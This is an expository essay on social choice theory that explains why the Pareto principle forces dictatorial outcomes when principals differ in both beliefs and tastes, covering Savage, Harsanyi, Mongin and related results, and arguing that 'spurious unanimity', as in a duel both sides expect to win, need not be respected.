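# Merging the preferences of people who hold different beliefs: the limits of the Pareto principle

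## Beliefs, tastes and the Pareto principle

Preference aggregation combines what several people want into one ranking of options, so that a single decision-maker can act for all of them. A trustee who manages a fund for two siblings has to do this, and so would an AI system that works for several departments of one company. The people or bodies the decision-maker acts for are its principals. The decision-maker can follow only one policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible series of observations. The principals may disagree about the policy because they have different tastes (they value the same outcomes differently), different beliefs (they assign different probabilities to the ways the world might be), or both.

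People often disagree about facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity but that people differ widely on how to get them. The two siblings might both want their fund to grow as fast as possible but disagree about every purchase, because one expects interest rates to fall and the other expects them to rise.

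A minimal demand on the decision-maker is that if every principal prefers one option to another, the group's ranking should also put that option higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle, after Vilfredo Pareto. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts how Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s showed that the principle leads to dictatorship when beliefs differ. To see why this is surprising, one needs some vocabulary from decision theory and an older theorem, from 1955, in which the principle works as one would hope.

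### States, acts and expected utility

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) describes a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. A state of the world is a description that leaves out nothing relevant. This problem has two states, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person, and an act attaches an outcome to each state. Leaving aside the option of throwing the egg away, the cook has two acts. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much the cook values each outcome.

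| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (5) | no omelet (−1) |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, extra washing-up (4) | five-egg omelet, extra washing-up (3) |

The utilities, and the probability of 0.8 that the egg is good, come from the university notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. This is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8 for the bowl and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 for the saucer, so the cook is indifferent. If the probability of a good egg is 0.9, the bowl has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 3.9. If it is 0.7, the saucer does, with 3.7 against 3.2. Two cooks with identical tastes will therefore prefer different acts if one puts the probability of a good egg above 0.8 and the other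 puts it below.

If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage splits the two states into four, one for each combination of egg and culinary fact. He treats the choice of any policy, however long, as one decision made at the start. Breaking the egg into a saucer, for example, involves a small policy of adding the egg if it is good and discarding it if it is not. He conceded that nobody could plan a whole life this way, or even a picnic. In practice, people limit themselves to a problem whose possibilities they can list.

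Decision theorists recover utility numbers from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4, and these numbers represent the same preferences equally well. As with temperature, the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$.

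Two travellers might rank every destination and every lottery over destinations identically, even though one enjoys Cardiff much more than the other. Nobody could detect this difference from their preferences alone, so comparing utility numbers between people requires a further assumption.

### Savage's theorem

The lottery method requires probabilities that are given in advance. Economists call a situation "risk" when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" when they are not, as in a horse race. The expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s deals with risk. Each option's description includes its probabilities, and the theory derives only the utilities. Savage dealt with uncertainty, so his acts specify an outcome in each state but no probabilities.

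He proved that probabilities turn up anyway. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy seven axioms, then there is a probability distribution $q$ over states and a utility function $u$ over outcomes such that the person prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s q(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s q(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

The sum is the act's subjective expected utility. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the theorem determines $q$ uniquely and $u$ up to the usual choice of scale and origin. The uniqueness of $q$ is why economists feel entitled to treat it as the person's beliefs.

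To extract the cook's probability, we can offer her a choice between a prize if the egg is good and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If she bets on the egg, she thinks it is more likely than not to be good. Comparing the egg with outcomes of longer and longer series of tosses narrows the interval that contains her probability. The method needs a rich set of acts, including many that nobody will ever offer her. It also needs the prize to be worth the same to her whether the egg is good or bad. If she would value the money more when the egg was bad, her bets would depend on her tastes as well as her beliefs, and her preferences would no longer determine a unique $q$.

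Everybody uses the same probabilities under risk, by construction. Under uncertainty, each principal has their own probability distribution, and there is usually no reason to expect any two to match.

### Versions of the Pareto principle

The Pareto principle comes in several strengths. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, sets them out; for any two options $x$ and $y$ they are:

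- *Pareto indifference*: if every principal is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, so is the group.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every principal prefers $x$ to $y$, so does the group.
- *Strict Pareto*: if at least one principal prefers $x$ to $y$ and all the others either agree or are indifferent, the group prefers $x$.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference and strict Pareto together.

Weak and strict Pareto differ when one principal prefers $x$ and the other is indifferent. Weak Pareto then allows the group any preference, while strict Pareto requires it to prefer $x$.

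When the options are uncertain, it also matters whether the Pareto principle applies to ex ante or ex post preferences. Ex ante preferences, which people hold before the uncertainty resolves, compare acts and depend on beliefs. Ex post preferences compare outcomes, once the state is known. Suppose two flatmates both want to spend their joint savings on a lottery ticket. The ex ante Pareto principle requires anyone acting for them to rank buying above not buying. The ex post principle requires only that the decision-maker rank the jackpot above the savings and the savings above a losing ticket, since both flatmates do. Whether the ticket is worth its price then depends on the decision-maker's own estimate of the odds.

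A group that satisfies the ex ante principle also satisfies the ex post one, because a certain outcome is an act that gives the same outcome in every state. The reverse does not hold. Here, "full Pareto principle" means the unrestricted ex ante principle, which requires the group to prefer one act to another whenever every principal does, whatever their reasons. Mongin's title hints at a doubt about those reasons.

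### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi asked what the ex ante principle implies under risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the two levels are connected by a Pareto condition. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. For every lottery $p$,

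$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b,$$

where $W$ is the group's utility function, $U_i$ is that of principal $i$, and the weights $a_i$ and the constant $b$ do not depend on the lottery. Harsanyi's original version used only Pareto indifference, which allows weights of any sign, so that a group might count a principal's satisfaction as a cost. Adding strict Pareto makes it possible to choose positive weights for everyone.

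Harsanyi assumed nothing about addition, so it can seem surprising that his theorem yields a sum. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows where the sum comes from with an example in which fruit is divided between two people, Ann and Bob. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, and each cares only about their own fruit. On each person's scale, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. An apple is worth 0.5 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.75 to Bob. On the group's scale, a banana each is worth 1 and a coconut each is worth 0. How good is it for the group if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

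Two plans give Ann and Bob fruit depending on the toss of a fair coin. Under the *together* plan, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them a coconut each. Under the *apart* plan, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both plans give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so each is indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference the group is too. Since the group maximises expected utility and two coconuts have zero value, the value of apple-and-strawberry must equal the sum of the values of apple-and-coconut and coconut-and-strawberry.

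The weights come from a similar swap. Ann is indifferent between an apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the group must be indifferent too, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth half as much as a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Suppose the group values a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob at 0.6, and the reverse at 0.4. Then an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.6. This derivation assumes that people's outcomes can be combined freely, with any fruit for Ann paired with any fruit for Bob. Proofs without that assumption exist, but they use linear algebra and are less intuitive.

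A group that departs from the theorem's weighted sum can overrule a preference that all its members share. Suppose Ann and Bob's group maximises expected utility but scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off, on scales that it takes to be comparable. It must choose between a guaranteed 0.4 for each person and a fair coin that gives one person 1 and the other 0. Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from the coin and prefer it. The group scores the guarantee at 0.4 and the coin at 0, because one of them gets 0 whichever way it lands, so it chooses the guarantee. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, makes this point about an AI that has to merge everyone's preferences into one utility function (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer). The post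 argues that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead such an AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group's utility stays close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities even when the group slightly violates the Pareto condition.

The theorem does not supply the weights, though. If Ann's utilities are multiplied by ten, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was and the group's choices stay the same. Somebody has to judge how much one unit on Ann's scale counts against one unit on Bob's, and their preferences do not contain that information. For a related reason, Amartya Sen disputed Harsanyi's claim to have vindicated utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the largest total well-being. Utilities of this kind represent how people rank gambles, and they need not be proportional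 to well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, for instance, summing utilities would favour giving two people five units of well-being each over giving one person ten and the other none, although the total well-being is equal.

Peter Diamond attacked the premise that a group should maximise expected utility. Suppose a single prize is worth 1 to either Ann or Bob, and the group weights them equally. Giving the prize to Ann and tossing a coin for it both have an expected sum of 1, so Harsanyi's group is indifferent between them. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Harsanyi answered that a group should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen replied that those standards were what was in dispute. Anyone persuaded by Diamond's example has a reason to reject the theorem's premises even when all the probabilities are common knowledge.

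Gilboa and colleagues point out that Harsanyi's framework assumes everybody faces the same lotteries, so people agree on the probabilities and differ only in taste. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine-learning paper on merging several objectives into one, includes the same caveat when it uses Harsanyi's theorem. The assumption is harmless for a roulette wheel, but for most of what a policy has to deal with there is no objective way to assign the probabilities, as Pivato and Tchouante put it in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022).

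In the fruit example, suppose Ann still thinks the coin is fair, while Bob has watched it land and puts the probability of heads at 0.7. By his estimate, the together plan now gives him a 0.7 chance of his strawberry, and the apart plan only 0.3. He is no longer indifferent between the plans, so Pareto indifference no longer applies, and the argument for adding utilities loses the step that relied on it. The decision-maker still needs a probability of heads to calculate an expected utility, and could use Ann's 0.5, Bob's 0.7 or a number in between. Can any of these probabilities, combined with any weights on the two utilities, preserve every preference that Ann and Bob share?

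## Why no merged view can respect every shared preference

No group probability respects every preference Ann and Bob share, unless the group copies either Ann or Bob in full. A smaller example from *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, 1989) makes the reason easier to see. Dick and Jane are both Bayesian decision makers, meaning that they rank acts by subjective expected utility. They disagree about how likely an event E is and how good a prize r is. They agree on the best and worst prizes, so both can use a scale on which the worst is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

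| | Probability of E | Utility of r |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average person | 0.2 | 0.25 |

An imaginary average person who splits both differences evenly seems like the obvious compromise. Two acts, f and g, each assign any remaining probability in a cell to the worst prize, which adds nothing to anyone's score.

| Act | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
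| f | 80% chance of r | 4% chance of the best prize |
| g | 21% chance of the best prize | 20% chance of r |

Dick scores f at 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.044 and g at 0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.039. Jane scores them at 0.124 and 0.119. Both prefer f by 0.005. The average person scores f at 0.072 and g at 0.082, so prefers g.

Changing the average person's probability for E would not help. If r is worth 0.25, g is better whether E happens (0.21 against 0.20) or not (0.05 against 0.04). Dick thinks f is better only if E does not happen, which he considers very likely, while Jane thinks it is better only if E does happen.

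### Only Dick and Jane are left

A compromise closer to Jane might still rank f above g. To find out which compromises pass every test of this kind, let $P$ be the group's probability of E and $U$ its utility for r. The value of f minus the value of g is then

$$0.8PU + 0.04(1-P) - 0.21P - 0.2(1-P)U = (P-0.2)(U-0.25) - 0.01.$$

So the group prefers f exactly when $(P-0.2)(U-0.25)$ is greater than 0.01. This product is 0.015 for both Dick and Jane, but 0 for the average person. For a group with $P = 0.29$ and $U = 0.385$, the product is about 0.012, so the group respects this particular preference.

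It fails on a slightly different pair of acts. If the 4% chance in f is lowered to 3.6% and the 21% chance in g is raised to 21.4%, Dick and Jane still prefer f, now by 0.001, but the group's product must exceed 0.014 instead of 0.01. Further changes of the same kind can bring this threshold arbitrarily close to 0.015, so a group that respects all of these shared preferences must have a product of at least 0.015.

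Simpler preferences limit $P$ and $U$ separately. Dick and Jane would both rather win the best prize if E happens than have any chance below 10% of winning it on a roulette wheel, and both would rather have any chance above 30% on the wheel than the bet on E. So $P$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Their shared preferences between r and chances of the best prize limit $U$ to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the same way.

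Inside that box, $P$ is always within 0.1 of 0.2, and $U$ is always within 0.15 of 0.25. The product is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. It must also be at least 0.015, so the only possible points are the two corners where it equals 0.015. These are Dick's corner, where $P$ and $U$ are both at their lowest, and Jane's, where both are at their highest.

A group that copies Dick satisfies weak Pareto, since it prefers whatever Dick prefers, but it violates strict Pareto. Dick is indifferent between a bet on E and a 10% chance on the wheel, while Jane prefers the bet. Strict Pareto therefore requires the group to prefer the bet, but a group that copies Dick is indifferent. Copying Jane also violates strict Pareto, because she is indifferent between the bet and a 30% chance on the wheel, while Dick prefers the 30% chance. So no merged view of their preferences satisfies strict Pareto.

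### A sum of products is not a product

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Take any bet that pays a prize $x$ if E happens and the worst prize otherwise. A principal who gives E probability $p$ and values $x$ at $u$ values the bet at $pu$, a belief multiplied by a taste. If the group maximises expected utility, it also values the bet at a single product, $p_0u_0$, where $p_0$ is its probability for E and $u_0$ is its value for $x$.

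The Pareto principle pulls in another direction. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, shows that Harsanyi's weighted sum carries over to uncertainty. A group that satisfies Pareto indifference must still use one, with each principal's expected utility now calculated from that principal's own probabilities. If there are two principals, and everyone values the best prize at 1 and the worst at 0, the weights are $a$ and $1-a$, and the bet must satisfy

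$$p_0u_0 = a\,p_1u_1 + (1-a)\,p_2u_2.$$

When the prize is the best one, all the utilities are 1 and the equation becomes $p_0 = ap_1 + (1-a)p_2$. When the group considers getting $x$ for certain, probabilities drop out and $u_0 = au_1 + (1-a)u_2$. The group's belief and its taste must both be averages, with the same weights. But an average of products is not, in general, the product of the averages. The difference between them is

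$$a\,p_1u_1 + (1-a)\,p_2u_2 - p_0u_0 = a(1-a)(p_1-p_2)(u_1-u_2).$$

This must be zero for every event and every prize. If the principals differ over some event and over some prize, it can be zero only if $a$ is 0 or 1, which gives one of them no weight. For Dick and Jane with equal weights, the difference is 0.25 × (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.015, the number that set the limit in the proof above.

A group could avoid the problem by averaging Dick's and Jane's scores for each act, without requiring the result to match the preferences of a single coherent person. Their scores average 0.084 for f and 0.079 for g, so f comes out ahead, as it should. The trouble is that the value of r relative to the best prize then depends on whether E happens. If E happens, the average scores are 0.2 for the best prize and 0.065 for r, so r is worth 32.5% of the best prize. If E does not happen, the averages are 0.8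 and 0.185, so r is worth only about 23% of the best prize. The percentages differ because Jane likes r more than Dick does, and her scores carry more weight when E happens because she thinks E more likely.

No single utility for r fits both figures, but a state-dependent utility, which values the same outcome differently in different states, would. However, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) that when such utilities are identifiable, two people can still compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

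### What the theorems establish

Economists had met the problem ten years before the Dick and Jane example. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) study general procedures that take any beliefs and values the members of a group might have and return a belief and a set of values for the group. They assume that the group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs, and the group's values only on the members' values. They also require that the group adopt any belief all its members share, and that the whole procedure guarantee Pareto optimality. They prove that the only ways of combining beliefs that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group takes its beliefs from one member.

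A rule that merges beliefs separately from tastes must turn probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 into the same merged probability whatever the two people want. If that probability is 0.2, the merged view will violate a shared preference when the two people have Dick's and Jane's tastes.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that tailoring the compromise to the people at hand, and letting the group's beliefs depend on their tastes, does little to help. He takes one fixed list of individual preferences and looks for any group preference that satisfies both Savage's axioms and a Pareto condition, without assuming that the group forms its beliefs and tastes separately. Under the weaker Pareto conditions, and given some technical restrictions, the only solutions are dictatorial, and under strong Pareto there are none.

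His later paper on experts reaches the same conclusions with acts like f and g, whose outcome in each state may itself be a lottery with known chances. It also describes an insurer who is considering a new type of cover and asks a panel of experts to rank the possible versions. The insurer does not know how to elicit probabilities, so it tries to build a coherent ranking from the experts' rankings. The theorem still applies, because the probabilities are implicit in the rankings.

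The technical restrictions are that the principals' beliefs must be independent, and so must their tastes. Beliefs are independent if no one's probability distribution is a weighted combination of the others', with negative weights allowed. Tastes are independent if no one's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Equivalently, for each principal, there are two lotteries between which only that principal has a preference. Ann and Bob meet this second condition because each cares only about their own fruit.

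| What is independent | Under weak Pareto | Under strict Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes | The group has one principal's beliefs | Possible only if all beliefs are the same |
| Beliefs | The group has one principal's tastes | Possible only if all tastes are the same or exact opposites |
| Both | The group has one principal's beliefs and tastes | Impossible |

Strict and strong Pareto are equivalent in this setting. Pareto indifference permits negative weights, so it also allows a group whose tastes are the reverse of one principal's.

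Ann and Bob's disagreement about the coin (0.5 against 0.7 for heads) shows how the first row works. Suppose Ann can bet that the coin landed heads or spin a wheel that gives her a 60% chance of winning. She gets a banana if she wins and a coconut if she loses, while Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann prefers the wheel and Bob is indifferent, so strict Pareto requires the group to prefer the wheel, which means the group's probability of heads must be below 0.6. If their roles are exchanged, Bob prefers the bet on the coin and Ann is indifferent, so the same probability must also be above 0.6, which is impossible. A group that gives Ann any weight has to use her probability in matters that concern only her, and the same is true of Bob.

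For any number of principals, Mongin reduces the problem to a single equation. If everyone's utility scale has its zero at the same outcome, then for every event and every outcome

$$\sum_i a_i u_i (p_0 - p_i) = 0.$$

When tastes are independent, each term has to be zero on its own, so every principal with a non-zero weight must hold exactly the group's beliefs. The word "dictator" can mislead here, because more than one principal can have weight. If four out of ten principals share the same beliefs, for example, the group can adopt those beliefs and weigh the four people's tastes against each other, but the other six get no weight. When beliefs are independent, the group can average the beliefs of several principals if they have the same tastes. All the weight has to go to one person only when tastes and beliefs are both independent.

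The exception for opposite tastes is a curiosity, but it follows from the same equation. Suppose one principal gives E a probability of 0.5, and another gives it 0.25 and has exactly the opposite tastes. A group with the first principal's tastes and a probability of 0.75, which is higher than either principal's, satisfies strict Pareto because its score for any act is twice the first principal's score plus the second's.

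With two people, independence requires only that their beliefs differ and that their tastes are neither the same nor exact opposites. With three or more, it is harder to satisfy. If E is the only uncertain event, three people can never have independent beliefs. For example, someone who gives E a probability of 0.2 is halfway between Dick and Jane. Mongin notes that non-dictatorial compromises can exist when independence fails.

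### When beliefs and tastes are uncorrelated

The simplest exceptions are groups whose members differ only in their tastes or only in their beliefs. If everyone has the same beliefs, the group can adopt them and add up the utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If everyone has the same tastes, the group can adopt those and use any weighted average of the beliefs. In both cases the group's score for an act is a weighted average of the members' scores, so if everyone prefers one act to another, that act gets the higher group score.

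People can differ in both beliefs and tastes and still have a compromise. Suppose two more people join Dick and Jane, one with Dick's beliefs and Jane's tastes, the other with Jane's beliefs and Dick's tastes. The four hold every combination of the two beliefs and the two tastes. Their values for a bet that pays r if E happens are 0.01, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03, which average 0.05. Someone with the group's average probability for E, 0.2, and its average utility for r, 0.25, would also value the bet at 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

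For every act built from these prizes, the average person's score is the average of the four scores, so the average person now satisfies full Pareto, even in its strict form. The average person is unchanged and still prefers g to f, by 0.082 to 0.072. But f no longer has unanimous support, because both newcomers prefer g. The first scores g at 0.093 and f at 0.068, and the second scores them at 0.077 and 0.052.

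The conflict between Dick and Jane therefore came from a correlation between what people believed and what they wanted: Jane was higher than Dick on both. Covariance measures this association as the average of the products minus the product of the averages. For Dick and Jane it is 0.065 − 0.05 = 0.015, the same gap as before. A negative covariance does just as much harm. If Dick and Jane swapped tastes, the covariance would be −0.015, and the average person would overrule a different set of shared preferences.

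When all the principals agree that one outcome is better than another, their utility scales can be fixed by giving each of those two outcomes the same value for everyone. A compromise then requires weights that make the covariance across people between the probability of each event and the utility of each outcome zero. Two people who differ in both beliefs and utilities can meet this condition only if one of them has no weight. A larger population might meet it, but exact balance across many events and outcomes would be a coincidence. Beliefs and utilities are also likely to be correlated for ordinary reasons. For instance, the people who would gain most from a new railway may also be the most confident that it will open on time.

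Because the weights can be chosen freely, a group can sometimes achieve balance by counting people unequally. In a group of 48 people like Dick, 48 like Jane, and one person of each mixed type, equal weights leave a covariance of about 0.014. The group can reduce it to zero by counting each of the two mixed people 48 times, but the other 96 might reasonably object.

The size of the covariance also limits how strong an overruled preference can be. With these three prizes and two states, the average person's comparison of any two acts differs from the average of Dick's and Jane's comparisons by at most twice the covariance, or 0.03. So the average person can overrule a preference they share only if their margins average no more than 0.03 on a scale where the best prize is worth 1. The theorems guarantee that some shared preference will be overruled, but not that it will be a strong one. Larger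 disagreements raise the limit. If the two people's probabilities and their utilities for r each differed by 0.8, the covariance would be 0.16 and the limit would be 0.32.

### Would another decision theory help?

All of this assumes that the principals and the group maximise subjective expected utility. Many decision theorists think people often do not, and some think they need not, especially when they have too little evidence to settle on one probability. Several rival theories let a person use a set of probabilities instead. These theories are more flexible, so they might seem to leave more room for compromise.

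Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, reach a more restrictive result. They consider, among other theories, the multiple-prior model, in which a cautious person scores each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. In their example, two such people admit every possible probability for two states, so their beliefs are identical. The first person values outcome $x$ at 0 and outcome $y$ at 1, while the second values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0. An act gives $x$ in one state and $y$ in the other. Each person's expected utility is lowest when the state that gives the other's preferred outcome is certain, so both score the act at 0.

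One of them, however, will be satisfied whatever happens. If the group weights them equally, both outcomes are worth 0.5 to it, so it scores the act at 0.5 even in the worst case. If a sure outcome worth 0.4 to each of them is also available, both people prefer it to the act, but the group prefers the act, even though the two do not disagree about any fact.

Their theorem covers a wide class of theories, including expected utility, the multiple-prior model and versions of both with state-dependent utility. It assumes that principals' tastes are diverse, in roughly the same sense as Mongin's independence condition, and that the group follows ordinary expected utility when comparing a suitable class of acts, such as those with the same outcome in every state. Under these assumptions, two or more principals can have positive weight only if all of them are neutral towards uncertainty. A neutral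 principal who values two acts equally also values a random mixture of them the same, whereas a cautious one may prefer the mixture as a hedge. If a principal with positive weight is not neutral, no one else can have positive weight, so that principal is a dictator.

Gajdos and colleagues show that the group can avoid this result by adding up the individual scores, as Harsanyi's group does, and giving up a weak version of Savage's "sure-thing principle". The principle requires that a preference between two acts not depend on what happens in states where the acts have the same outcome. In the example, the group would then score the act at 0 and choose the sure outcome, as both people want. But to agree with its members, it would choose something it values at 0.4 in every state over something it values at 0.5 in every state, which is a serious drawback.

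Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, drops the sure-thing principle but keeps a complete and transitive ranking, a continuity condition and expected utility for lotteries with known chances. He also keeps dominance, which requires the group to prefer an act whose outcome it considers at least as good in every state and better in some. Given diverse tastes, these conditions are compatible with strong Pareto only if every principal maximises expected utility and all of them have the same beliefs. Weakening the theory of rational choice therefore makes the problem worse, because even people with identical beliefs can now have preferences that no group ranking can respect, if some of them do not maximise expected utility. Relaxing strong Pareto to weak Pareto lets the group follow a dictator, as it did with Dick and Jane.

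Another approach lets the group leave some choices unranked. In a theory due to Truman Bewley, a person holds a set of probabilities and ranks one act at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Otherwise the person leaves the two unranked. In 2016, Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon found that when such people form a group, the group's set must lie within the set of every principal who has positive weight. If Dick's probabilities for E ran from 0.05 to 0.2 and Jane's from 0.15 to 0.35, the group could use 0.15 to 0.2. If their ranges did not overlap, the group would have to give Dick or Jane no weight.

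This looks like a promising result for people who are open-minded enough to overlap. Kensei Nakamura's theorem in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* shows that overlap is not enough once people consider some probabilities more plausible than others. In Nakamura's model, a function $c$ assigns each probability distribution $p$ a number that is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. A person ranks act $f$ at least as high as act $g$ if, for every $p$,

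$$\sum_s p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) \ge \sum_s p(s)u(g(s)).$$

The inequality is easy to satisfy when $c(p)$ is large, so implausible distributions rarely prevent a preference. Bewley's theory is the special case in which $c$ is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The more general preferences can leave acts unranked and even violate transitivity, so Nakamura requires very little of the group's preferences.

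Assuming diverse tastes once more, Nakamura proves that a group which respects all unanimous weak preferences must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with weights $\alpha_i$ that are not negative. Its plausibility function $c_0$ must also satisfy

$$c_0(p) \ge \alpha_i c_i(p)$$

for every principal $i$ and every distribution $p$. The group has to find at least one distribution most plausible, and there $c_0(p)$ is zero. Each $\alpha_i c_i(p)$ must then be zero too, so every principal with a positive weight must also find that distribution most plausible. The absence of a distribution that all principals find most plausible is therefore sufficient for the impossibility. Suppose Dick and Jane both took every probability between 0.1 and 0.3 seriously, but Dick found 0.19 most plausible and Jane 0.21. The group would still have to ignore one of them.

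When the principals do have such a distribution in common, a group with Bewley's kind of preferences can respect all their shared preferences and give every principal a positive weight. It ranks options using only the distributions that everyone finds most plausible. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki had found the same condition in a 2008 study of markets. If people have complete and transitive preferences of a similar kind, and the total amount to be shared is certain, an efficient allocation without any betting exists exactly when they all find some distribution most plausible.

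## When unanimous agreement gives no reason to act

A group with a single set of beliefs and tastes has to overrule some preferences its members share. How bad this is depends on whether those preferences deserve respect, and Gilboa and colleagues doubt that all of them do. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back out. One will win and the other will die.

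| Outcome | First man's utility | Second man's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −2 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −2 |

A man who gives himself a chance $p$ of winning expects $p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$ from the duel. This is better than staying at home only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man puts his own chance of winning at 85%, so each expects a gain of 0.10 and wants to fight. The full Pareto principle then requires society to rank the duel above no duel.

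The two men's chances of winning add up to 170%, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. If they agreed on any probability, at least one would back out. A group that weights them equally loses 2 whoever wins, so it does not need to know who is the better shot. The group still loses, whoever wins, if it gives the first man any weight between 1/6 and 5/6.

The two men disagree about which outcome of the duel is better and which is likelier, and these disagreements cancel out, so both want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use this agreement to justify the duel, though they do not argue that society should forbid it.

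They compare the duel with an older example from Howard Raiffa's 1968 book on decision analysis. A decision-maker consults several experts, who each supply probabilities and utilities. The experts may all prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* works through a version with two experts, two options and two states.

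| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of x (state 1, state 2) | Utility of y (state 1, state 2) | Expected utility of x | Expected utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Second expert | 0.7 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 0.45 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Both experts recommend y, but x has the higher average utility in both states. As in the duel, x therefore has the higher expected utility whatever the probabilities. Raiffa thought the decision-maker should follow the averages.

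Metschl is less sure that the two cases are alike. Society can form its own view of duelling, whatever the two gentlemen think, but Raiffa's decision-maker has only the experts' opinions, which makes it stranger to reject the one thing they agree on. On the other hand, a decision-maker who chooses y will struggle to say which probabilities and utilities justify the choice, unless they are those of one expert.

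### Mongin's argument

Mongin coined the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement. He wrote his paper on it in 1997, but it was not printed until 2016. Fleurbaey's obituary of him, *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020* (2020), gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Mongin imagines an observer who has to rank options on society's behalf. Everyone in this society is rational and can explain their preferences, so the problem does not come from confusion or carelessness. He makes three claims about the observer:

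1. She needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. She may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them.

The third claim fits the spirit of the Pareto principle, under which the observer may not add values of her own. Together with the second claim, it means that she can only take her reasons from other people. She can adopt their reasons if they all have the same ones. If their reasons conflict, she needs a further rule to decide between them, which the third claim rules out, so their agreement does not oblige her to share their preference.

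It does not oblige her to take the opposite view either. She might still conclude that the option everyone wants is right, but she would have to side with one person's reasons or rely on a principle of her own. Harsanyi's weights on people's utilities could supply such a principle, but the weights do not come from the Pareto principle.

What counts as a reason depends on the theory of choice. In expected utility theory, a person's only reasons for a choice are the probabilities they assign to states and the utilities they assign to outcomes, so Mongin compares those. If he had instead counted "I expect to win" as a reason both duellists share, their agreement would have looked genuine.

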